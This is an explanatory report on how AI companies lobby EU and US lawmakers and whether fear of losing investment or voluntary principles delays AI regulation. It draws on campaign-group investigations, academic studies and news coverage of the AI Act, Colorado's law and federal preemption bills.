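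Business usually gets most of the meetings in Brussels. Companies and business associations accounted for 69% of meetings with commissioners' staff in 2025, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which takes the figure from the news service Table.Media. The report is by LobbyControl, a German campaign group that often works with Corporate Europe Observatory. The figures for AI policy cover different years and officials, but AI policy appears to have been more tilted toward industry than EU policy in general.

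Companies also had better access to the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the voluntary text that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes the process based on interviews with participants. The Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. It invited the model developers to separate workshops with the experts chairing the work. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app, where participants voted on which ones the chairs should answer. In meetings, they could speak only in an agreed slot and could react to other people's comments only with emojis. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when little could still be changed.

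Developers know how the models work and have to carry out the tests, so there is a reasonable case for talking to them separately. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain also pointed out to the investigators that the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Neither point explains why civil society had to wait until the end. The Commission seems to have done something similar with the 2026 amendment to the Act. LobbyControl counts 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants in five workshops the Commission held while preparing its package of digital amendments.

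### What companies spend

Spending figures show how much companies care about policy, but not how much influence they buy. The digital industry declares €151 million a year in lobbying costs in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). The 23 biggest spenders account for €73 million, and Meta alone declares more than €10 million. About 890 full-time lobbyists work on tech policy there, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The spending covers all digital policy, including privacy and competition law. Companies also report the figures themselves, with little outside checking. LobbyControl found at least 16 implausibly high budgets among the 189 largest declared by companies in all industries, and suspects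 that others are too low.

Lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), though its lobbyists work on much besides AI.

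More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Only 30% of them represented software and services companies. The rest represented industries such as health care, finance, manufacturing and defence, which mostly use AI rather than build it. A law like Colorado's 2024 act would have put duties on those industries as deployers.

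The largest sums went into the November 2026 elections. By September, AI developers, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The biggest AI super PACs, backed by people from OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, aimed to block state AI rules and defeat lawmakers who promoted them (Stan, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, 2026). However, Anthropic gave money to Public First, a group that supports AI regulation, so the $180 million includes money for both sides.

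White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive contests that had a result by 4 November. Across the 12 races, the PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

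The midterm results are a poor measure of the AI industry's political influence. Most of the Republicans whom the AI groups backed lost in a good year for Democrats, and they might have lost anyway. The groups did well in safe seats, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that their candidates were always going to win there. An industry can gain from such donations if the winners remember them. Lawmakers may also avoid a fight with a group that can spend millions against them next time, even if it lost this time. Neither of these effects would appear in the election results.

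### OpenAI's paper on general-purpose systems

In September 2022, EU lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have subjected them to the AI Act's heaviest duties. That month OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. In the paper, which *Time* published in June 2023, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work.

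Parliament's version of the Act, adopted in June 2023, followed neither of the proposals OpenAI had opposed. It created a separate set of lighter duties for "foundation models", large models that companies can adapt to many uses. OpenAI told *Time* it had written the paper at policymakers' request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meanwhile touring the world calling for AI regulation.

OpenAI got what it wanted, but others had asked for it too. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Google and the American Chamber of Commerce also met frequently with members of Parliament. Axel Voss, a conservative German member, objected that the high-risk label would cover many harmless activities. His objection has some merit, since people use the same model to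 write birthday poems and to screen job applicants. The document shows that OpenAI asked for a lighter rule, but not how much of the outcome was due to the company's influence, its allies' influence or the strength of the argument.

### What companies asked for in 2023, and what they got

Corporate Europe Observatory also obtained papers that companies had sent to EU governments during the trilogue, the closed final talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Meta's paper was 134 pages long. It copied the negotiators' four-column layout but filled the last column, where the agreed text would go, with "Meta's suggestion".

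The campaign group's report appeared in November 2023, before the negotiations ended. The table compares some of the companies' requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Request | Who asked | What the Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Apply transparency rules only to images, audio and video, or only to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Refused. Chatbots must identify themselves, and the marking rule includes text |
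| Drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly refused. Developers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Reject a special tier of rules for the most advanced models | Google | Refused. Developers of these models have extra duties |
| Report energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Mostly granted. Developers document energy consumption but not wider effects |
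| Remove the references to independent experts from the rules on models | Microsoft | Granted. Developers may do the required testing themselves |
| Let companies judge whether a system on the high-risk list really is high-risk | Many companies, in various forms | Granted with limits. Systems that profile people always count as high-risk |

The companies got roughly half of what they wanted on these six points. The list is not a representative sample, but it includes failed requests, which campaign groups have little reason to look for. The successful requests mostly concerned who checks a company's work. Companies were less successful when they asked to remove a duty that the public could easily understand.

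### The retreat of November 2023

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The European Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes this turnaround to intense lobbying by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose chief executives had all travelled to Europe that year.

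The campaign group's own research points to a different set of lobbyists. France hoped Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister then advising Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prevent European companies from building large language models. He also helped organise an open letter against the rules from 150 European companies. A government that wants a national champion may listen more closely to a start-up of 18 people than to Google. This was industry lobbying, but it worked because governments already wanted what the companies offered.

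The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 agreement put binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on developers of the most capable models. The final duties for most models were weaker than those in Parliament's June 2023 text, which required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. But the Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so the Act became stricter on this point during the years when companies lobbied hardest about it.

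### Copied wording

The Code of Practice provides the closest match between a request and a result. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers to ask the drafters to remove "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. The final Code leaves discrimination out of the four risks that developers must assess, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

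The shared wording proves that the two companies coordinated, but not that the drafters followed them. The drafters had a legal reason to narrow the list, since the Act defines systemic risk in terms of the abilities of the most powerful models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. Still, they narrowed it soon after the companies asked, and against the wishes of civil society groups. The same draft loosened the copyright rules, as the companies had also asked. A duty to check whether other people's datasets were lawful became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them.

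Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found similar matches between industry requests and the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest tech companies, wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the relevant standards appeared. The Commission's proposal tied the start to the standards, though with a shorter wait for listed uses such as hiring. The Commission also proposed to delete a registration duty for companies that decide their own listed systems are not high-risk, as DigitalEurope and another association, Dot Europe, had wanted.

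Parliament and the Council then changed both points, setting fixed dates for the high-risk duties and keeping the registration duty in a simplified form. The Commission's draft was therefore closer to industry's requests than the final law was. The campaigners published their comparison in January 2026, six months before the final vote, so it could not account for these changes. They also concentrated on requests that the Commission had accepted. Meta had asked for a pause in the whole Act and did not get one.

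### Who wrote Colorado's replacement

In Colorado, the business lobby influenced the process of rewriting the state's 2024 act. Governor Jared Polis set up a working group on the rewrite at the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to a Colorado Newsline report republished by Route Fifty. The *Denver Post* reported that the group's format resembled one the Chamber had proposed earlier. The group's meetings were not fully open to the public. The bill that replaced the act closely resembled the group's draft, which left out the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

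This is stronger evidence than a matching clause, because an interested party helped design the body that wrote the draft. But other facts complicate the lobbying explanation. The working group was unanimous, and the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and progressive groups, said it was "cautiously optimistic" about the bill. Polis had also had doubts about the original act since the day he signed it, and in 2025 he and five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, pressed the legislature to delay it.

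The Chamber was therefore helping the governor do what he already wanted to do. Without it, Colorado would probably still have narrowed the act, since the governor, the Justice Department and xAI, which had sued, were all pushing in that direction. A more open process might have kept some of the dropped duties, such as annual impact assessments, but there is no way to be sure.

### Studies of influence

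Political scientists have tried to measure the effect of lobbying using larger samples. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compared the positions of more than 1,000 companies and other groups with the outcomes of 70 legislative proposals the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. Business groups were less successful than citizen groups. One reason was that the Commission usually proposed new regulation, so business was often defending existing rules against a bill that was already advancing.

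This fits the first years of the AI Act, when the Commission proposed a law and companies tried to limit it. But in 2025 the Commission itself proposed to loosen the Act, and civil society groups had to defend the existing text.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington. The side with more money often failed to win, but whoever defended existing policy had a large advantage. That helps to explain why Congress has not passed a general AI law. A bill has to get through many stages, and companies that want to prevent federal regulation only have to stop it at one.

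For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how regulatory capture might happen, meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its private interests at the public's expense. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions lawmakers take seriously. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. This small sample shows how informed people think influence works, but not how often it succeeds.

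Agenda-setting could matter a great deal without showing up in any comparison of texts, because a rule that nobody proposes has no text to compare. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looks for it in six US Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. It finds that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that participants presented some kinds of regulation as unworkable or even un-American. But one of the hearings was for former insiders, who came largely to warn senators about the companies they had left, so a witness's industry experience doesn't necessarily mean loyalty to the industry.

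### What companies tell American regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests one possible route to regulatory capture, the written comments that anyone can submit when a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies understand.

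The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests related to AI. They removed very short comments, mass mailings and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked its accuracy against a sample they had labelled by hand, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea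 that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators.

The study measures what commenters supplied, not whether an agency changed its policy as a result, and many of the 40 requests led only to guidance or a report. A company with direct access to officials may not need to cite evidence in its comments. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Their results do undercut the common argument that companies should have more say because they bring better evidence, since in public comments they mostly don't.

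Earlier research on comments is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses disproportionately influence final rules. A later study by Love, which Tran and colleagues also review, covered 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments from wealthy groups to reject them, partly to build a record that would survive a court challenge.

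### When companies want a law

Not all companies lobby against regulation. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI or Nvidia, according to the campaign group Issue One. Anthropic has publicly supported binding safety rules, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. Trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

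Developers had also disagreed about SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill that became law was acceptable to more developers. They seem to have influenced the law's content without having the power to block it altogether.

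The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. SB 53 fits that theory poorly, since its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, not to their smaller rivals. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish strong capture, which makes a regulation worse for the public than no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces its benefits. Even if companies weakened SB 53 and the EU AI Act, both laws probably still leave the public better off than no law would, which would make this weak capture at most.

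Many companies also lobby for a single federal law to replace differing state rules. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company may want one national rule because fifty sets of paperwork are expensive, because it hopes the national rule will be weaker, or for both reasons, and its lobbying records would look the same in each case.

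### What survives legal drafting

Lawyers and officials have to turn any request into text that fits the rest of the law and can survive a challenge in court. Many requests fail this test, whoever makes them. Google and Microsoft complained that the draft Code would harm innovation, but an engineer cannot act on the instruction "do not harm innovation", or on a campaigner's demand that AI respect democracy.

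The filter does much less against a precise request. Replacing a ban with "reasonable efforts" takes a few words, which a drafter can paste in. Large companies can afford staff to write such changes for every article, as Meta's 134 pages show, while many civil society groups have one or two people following the whole process. Legal objections do not always stop a well-drafted request. In 2023 Parliament's lawyers warned that letting companies decide whether their systems were high-risk conflicted with the aim of the AI Act. The negotiators adjusted the wording but kept the exemption.

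## Do governments hold back for fear of losing investment or the AI race?

A company that lobbies against a rule often warns that it will build or sell its products somewhere else, and governments take the warning seriously. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's version of the Colorado act in March 2025, writing that it would harm job creation and business investment in the state. Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. The *Guardian* reported the following February that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to avoid making the country less attractive to AI companies. The government has still not imposed the promised duties on model developers.

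### The argument as a game

The case for waiting has four steps:

1. AI companies can leave a place with strict rules or keep their products out of it.
2. A government that regulates alone therefore loses more in investment, jobs and technology than it gains in protection.
3. Rival governments will not adopt similar rules.
4. So each government waits for the others.

Economists call this regulatory competition. Suppose governments A and B each choose whether to regulate. Good rules are worth 2 points to a country after compliance costs. If only one country regulates, it loses 3 points of investment to the other. In each cell, A's result comes first.

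| | B regulates | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A waits** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Country A does better by waiting, whatever country B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B regulates, and 0 instead of −1 if B waits. B is in the same position, so both wait and get 0, although each would get 2 if both regulated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If both countries already had rules, each would gain by repealing its own, which produces a race to the bottom.

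The result changes if companies withhold products instead of moving. The country that regulates alone still loses 3 points, but its rival may gain only 1, because a chatbot that Europeans cannot use creates few jobs in America. With 1 in place of 3 in the table, A does best to regulate if B does (2 against 1) and to wait if B waits (0 against −1). Neither government then wants to regulate first, but neither would repeal its rules while the other kept its own. An international agreement could get both to regulate, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each side would still be tempted to cheat.

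If regulating alone costs less than the 2 points that the rules are worth, both governments regulate and the argument for waiting fails.

Stalemate seems to describe AI better, because most AI laws apply where a company sells its product, regardless of where it has its offices. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a system on the European market. A Paris start-up that moves to London must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. Rules on how developers train models are easier to avoid. In 2025 Getty Images dropped its main copyright claim against Stability AI in a London court because it could not show that the company had trained its image generator in Britain.

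### When one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the opposite process in 2012 and called it the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for it: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict rules, a target that cannot easily move (consumers rather than capital, for example), and a product that is expensive to make in several versions. When all five hold, it is cheapest for a company to follow the strictest rule everywhere. The company may then ask its own government to adopt the rule, so that domestic competitors bear the same costs.

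Companies sometimes apply EU rules to customers elsewhere. The EU required new phones to have USB-C ports from the end of 2024, and Apple switched all its new iPhones in 2023, including those it sold in America. Microsoft likewise extended the main rights in the GDPR to its customers worldwide.

If the Brussels effect works for AI, a government that regulates alone loses little, since companies do not escape its rules by favouring another country. But the effect can give other governments a reason to wait, because if American companies already build their products to European rules, Congress can leave regulation to the EU.

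In a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread in this way, particularly through large American companies that sell high-risk systems. Schwab and colleagues describe a counterargument by Christoph (2026) that AI fails Bradford's last condition. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data, and running a weaker second system elsewhere made no economic sense. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same in every market while its documentation changes.

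A company could, for instance, sell the same hiring software to customers in Munich and Dallas, but give the Munich customer a full technical file and risk assessment and the Dallas customer only a short manual. The Dallas customer's applicants would get little benefit from the European rules. Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, because reducing their risk may mean changing the model itself. This exception applies only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to influence development.

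Iradukunda (2025) argues that this exception already covers the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign will follow the Code worldwide.

Each argument seems right about different duties. A developer that trains its model to refuse help with biological weapons has little reason to train a separate model without that safeguard for Ohio. But the Code lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk, so the company is largely spreading its own safety policy. Companies can vary notices and technical files by country at little cost. Some requirements fall in between. For example, the AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, and once engineers have built a stop button, they will probably leave it in every version.

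Companies can also divide markets by refusing to serve one of them. Meta's September 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

Other governments' willingness to copy the EU also matters. Anton Leicht thinks technology rules spread more easily when few politicians were paying attention to them. The United States now treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its law.

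### Europe after the Draghi report

The most influential European statement of the fear of falling behind is *The Future of European Competitiveness* (September 2024), a report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. It estimated that the EU needed €750–800 billion of extra investment a year. It praised the aims of the GDPR and the AI Act but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI companies.

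According to Draghi's report, 40 of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. But they left before the AI Act existed, and Draghi's main explanation was that they could not find enough capital or grow easily across Europe's divided markets. An AI law would change where founders go only if it made those problems noticeably worse.

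In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Two months later the Commission proposed the amendment that postponed them to December 2027 or later. Raposo notes that the amendment was accompanied by talk of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", which made it seem that Brussels had taken Draghi's advice.

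The Commission estimated that its whole package of digital amendments, which also covered privacy, data and cybersecurity law, would save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is less than 1% of the extra investment Draghi wanted in a single year.

The amendment also gave most of its relief to the companies least able to leave. Banks, employers and machinery makers got more time, but developers of general-purpose models, who can most easily keep a product out of Europe, did not. If the Commission had mainly feared that companies would leave, it would probably have given those developers relief first, so complaints about cost explain the pattern better.

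Foreign governments can also pressure countries not to regulate. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In the game above, such threats increase what a country loses by regulating alone, even if no company moves.

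### Washington against the states

Trump has applied the same argument within the United States. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Trump argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hardest for start-ups. He also objects that some state laws force models to produce false results and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

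Congress had already declined to block state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were seeking support for similar language again in November. The order followed three weeks later.

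A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Trump instead used several forms of pressure:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enacted conflicting laws or would not promise to stop enforcing them.
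- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices does so.

The funding threat resembles the game, except that the federal government, rather than the market, punishes the state that regulates. It has been slow to take effect. Commerce was due to release the list by 11 March 2026 but had not done so when the law firm Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, after the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Jenner & Block also noted that the Justice Department did not mention the task force in its press statement or effects on interstate commerce in its complaint. The Justice Department's case against Colorado rested on equal protection, so the court had no reason to consider the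 AI race.

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law expressly, when Congress writes this into a statute, or impliedly, when a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one or enters a field that Congress meant to occupy alone. EPIC denies that the FTC has the authority to preempt state laws, a dispute that only courts can settle.

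### Ceilings and floors

Congress can preempt state laws by setting a *ceiling*, which stops states from requiring more than federal law does, or a *floor*, which sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would let it stand.

Members of Congress have proposed both, along with a White House request for a single national standard.

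| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Preempt those that impose "undue burdens" | A recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | Block rules on developing models for three years; leave rules on using them | Superseded by the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Block new duties on developers in three areas of frontier safety | Not passed; its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
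| September 2026 | Senate draft on catastrophic risk | Override state AI laws, with no text published | Talks stalled before the election |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Replace weaker laws and keep stronger ones | Summary published; full text to follow |

The March framework has seven priorities, including child safety and economic growth. The law firm Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint* describes the framework's preemption proposal as part of a national strategy for "global AI dominance". The bills that followed were less friendly to industry than that phrase suggests.

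Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft. It would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as part of California's watermark law and its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards.

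Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours. Even with the three-year limit, a state could not have responded to a new danger from model development during that period, and three years is a long time in AI.

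Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its preemption of state law is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says it covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the companies that use AI, and apply general laws to developers.

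The bill's federal duties are stricter than those in California's SB 53. Large developers would need an independent compliance audit every year. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to give a government-licensed verifier continuing access to their records. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. The legislators who wrote the bill probably don't believe that strict rules would lose the AI race.

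Senators were considering something similar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By the end of September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress.

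After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Trahan announced on 19 November that her revised bill calls for "floor preemption", a federal minimum that states may exceed. She promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that constraint to favour light regulation. It could just as easily produce no law at all, since Trump wants a federal standard that states may not exceed.

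Six months after the order, Levy found states increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, about a week after the order, and Illinois has since passed its own. Colorado did retreat, but two months before Trump acted, its governor had already set up the group that drafted the replacement law.

State legislators have reasons to discount the threat of losing investment. A company cannot easily stop serving New York, and the cost of complying with fifty different laws falls on companies across the country instead of on the state that adds one more. California might seem to have the most to lose, and Governor Newsom began his 2024 veto of SB 1047 by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which required less of them, so the fear of losing investment may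 have made California's law less strict without preventing it.

### Have companies left or withheld products?

Companies have certainly withheld AI products from Europe, usually for months. The laws behind the best-known cases were mostly not AI laws.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in July 2023, nearly four months after the United States | Privacy; questions from the Irish data protection regulator |
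| Meta's AI assistant | Planned for mid-2024, launched in March 2025 with fewer features | Privacy; training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Spring 2025, about five months after the United States | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images | Excluded by licence from September 2024 | Regulatory uncertainty, chiefly over privacy |

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all four decisions. Companies may have been anticipating those duties, but each delay can be explained without the Act. These cases support the weaker form of the first step in the argument for waiting, since companies held products back without moving away. They also show that a government can lose access to AI products without passing an AI law.

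Evidence on investment is strongest for the GDPR. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States and found that European technology companies raised money less often, and in smaller amounts, after the law took effect. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around the same time and that the number of new apps fell by half. The fear of losing investment therefore has some basis, but both studies cover a privacy law that applied to almost every app at once, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to a minority of systems.

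An early forecast of the AI Act's effect on investment did not allow enough for how few systems would bear its full compliance costs. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes new technology regulation, predicted that the Act would cut AI investment in Europe by almost 20%. The forecast relied on a study for the Commission that put the added cost at up to 17% of investment in a system. The study's researchers replied that this figure was for a high-risk system whose maker had previously done nothing to comply, and that only 5–15% of systems would be high-risk. If a tenth of AI spending went to high-risk systems, the added cost would be at most 1.7% of all AI spending.

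Mistral's experience also counts against the more extreme warnings, including the one its own adviser Cédric O gave in 2023. The company signed the Code of Practice and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began, though it might have raised more without the rules. Britain has no general AI law, but that has not made it a rival to America. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at about $4.5 billion in the UK and $109 billion in the United States.

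Share prices provide more recent but weaker evidence. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 midterms, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) connects the fall with investors' expectations of the new Congress. The fall suggests that investors expected lower profits, but it doesn't show that any company will move or cancel a project. It also can't show how much of the reaction was to AI regulation rather than to anything else a change of power might bring.

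China's record weakens the assumption that rivals will not regulate. Its rule on generative AI took effect two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models, and DeepSeek still competed with the best American developers in early 2025. This shows that a country can regulate public chatbots and remain competitive in AI. But the rule exempts research and internal use, so it is much weaker evidence that a country can restrict training and remain competitive.

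Economists will be able to measure how the AI Act's high-risk duties affect investment only after December 2027, for example by comparing makers of hiring software in the EU with similar companies in Britain. If the EU postpones the duties again for fear of losing investment, economists will have to wait longer to find out whether that fear was justified.

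## Do voluntary principles prepare the way for law or take its place?

Governments that hesitate to legislate on AI can often point to voluntary promises instead. Britain co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but British law still does not require any developer to have one. Some scholars expect such promises to become law, others think they help politicians avoid legislating, and still others think they work better than a law would.

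### First draft, substitute or better tool

One view treats soft law as a first draft of binding law, in which governments try out a norm at little legal risk and later enact the parts that work. Scholars often cite Abbott and Snidal for this view, but their 2000 article makes the more cautious claim that soft law is sometimes a step toward harder law and often the better choice in its own right.

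Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that states can test international commitments on AI before formalising them, as they did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The three would prefer a treaty, but they want soft-law bodies in place first so that negotiators have something to build on. Of the five parts of their proposed international framework, only the part with enforcement powers would need a treaty.

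Ben Wagner argued the opposite in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), claiming that technology companies were promoting ethics as an alternative to regulation. Critics call this ethics washing, which means publishing principles mainly to look responsible and keep regulators away. Wagner proposed tests for telling serious commitments from empty ones, including independent outside oversight and a clear account of how the commitments relate to existing law. Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), accepted that companies misuse ethics in this way but warned critics not to dismiss moral argument altogether.

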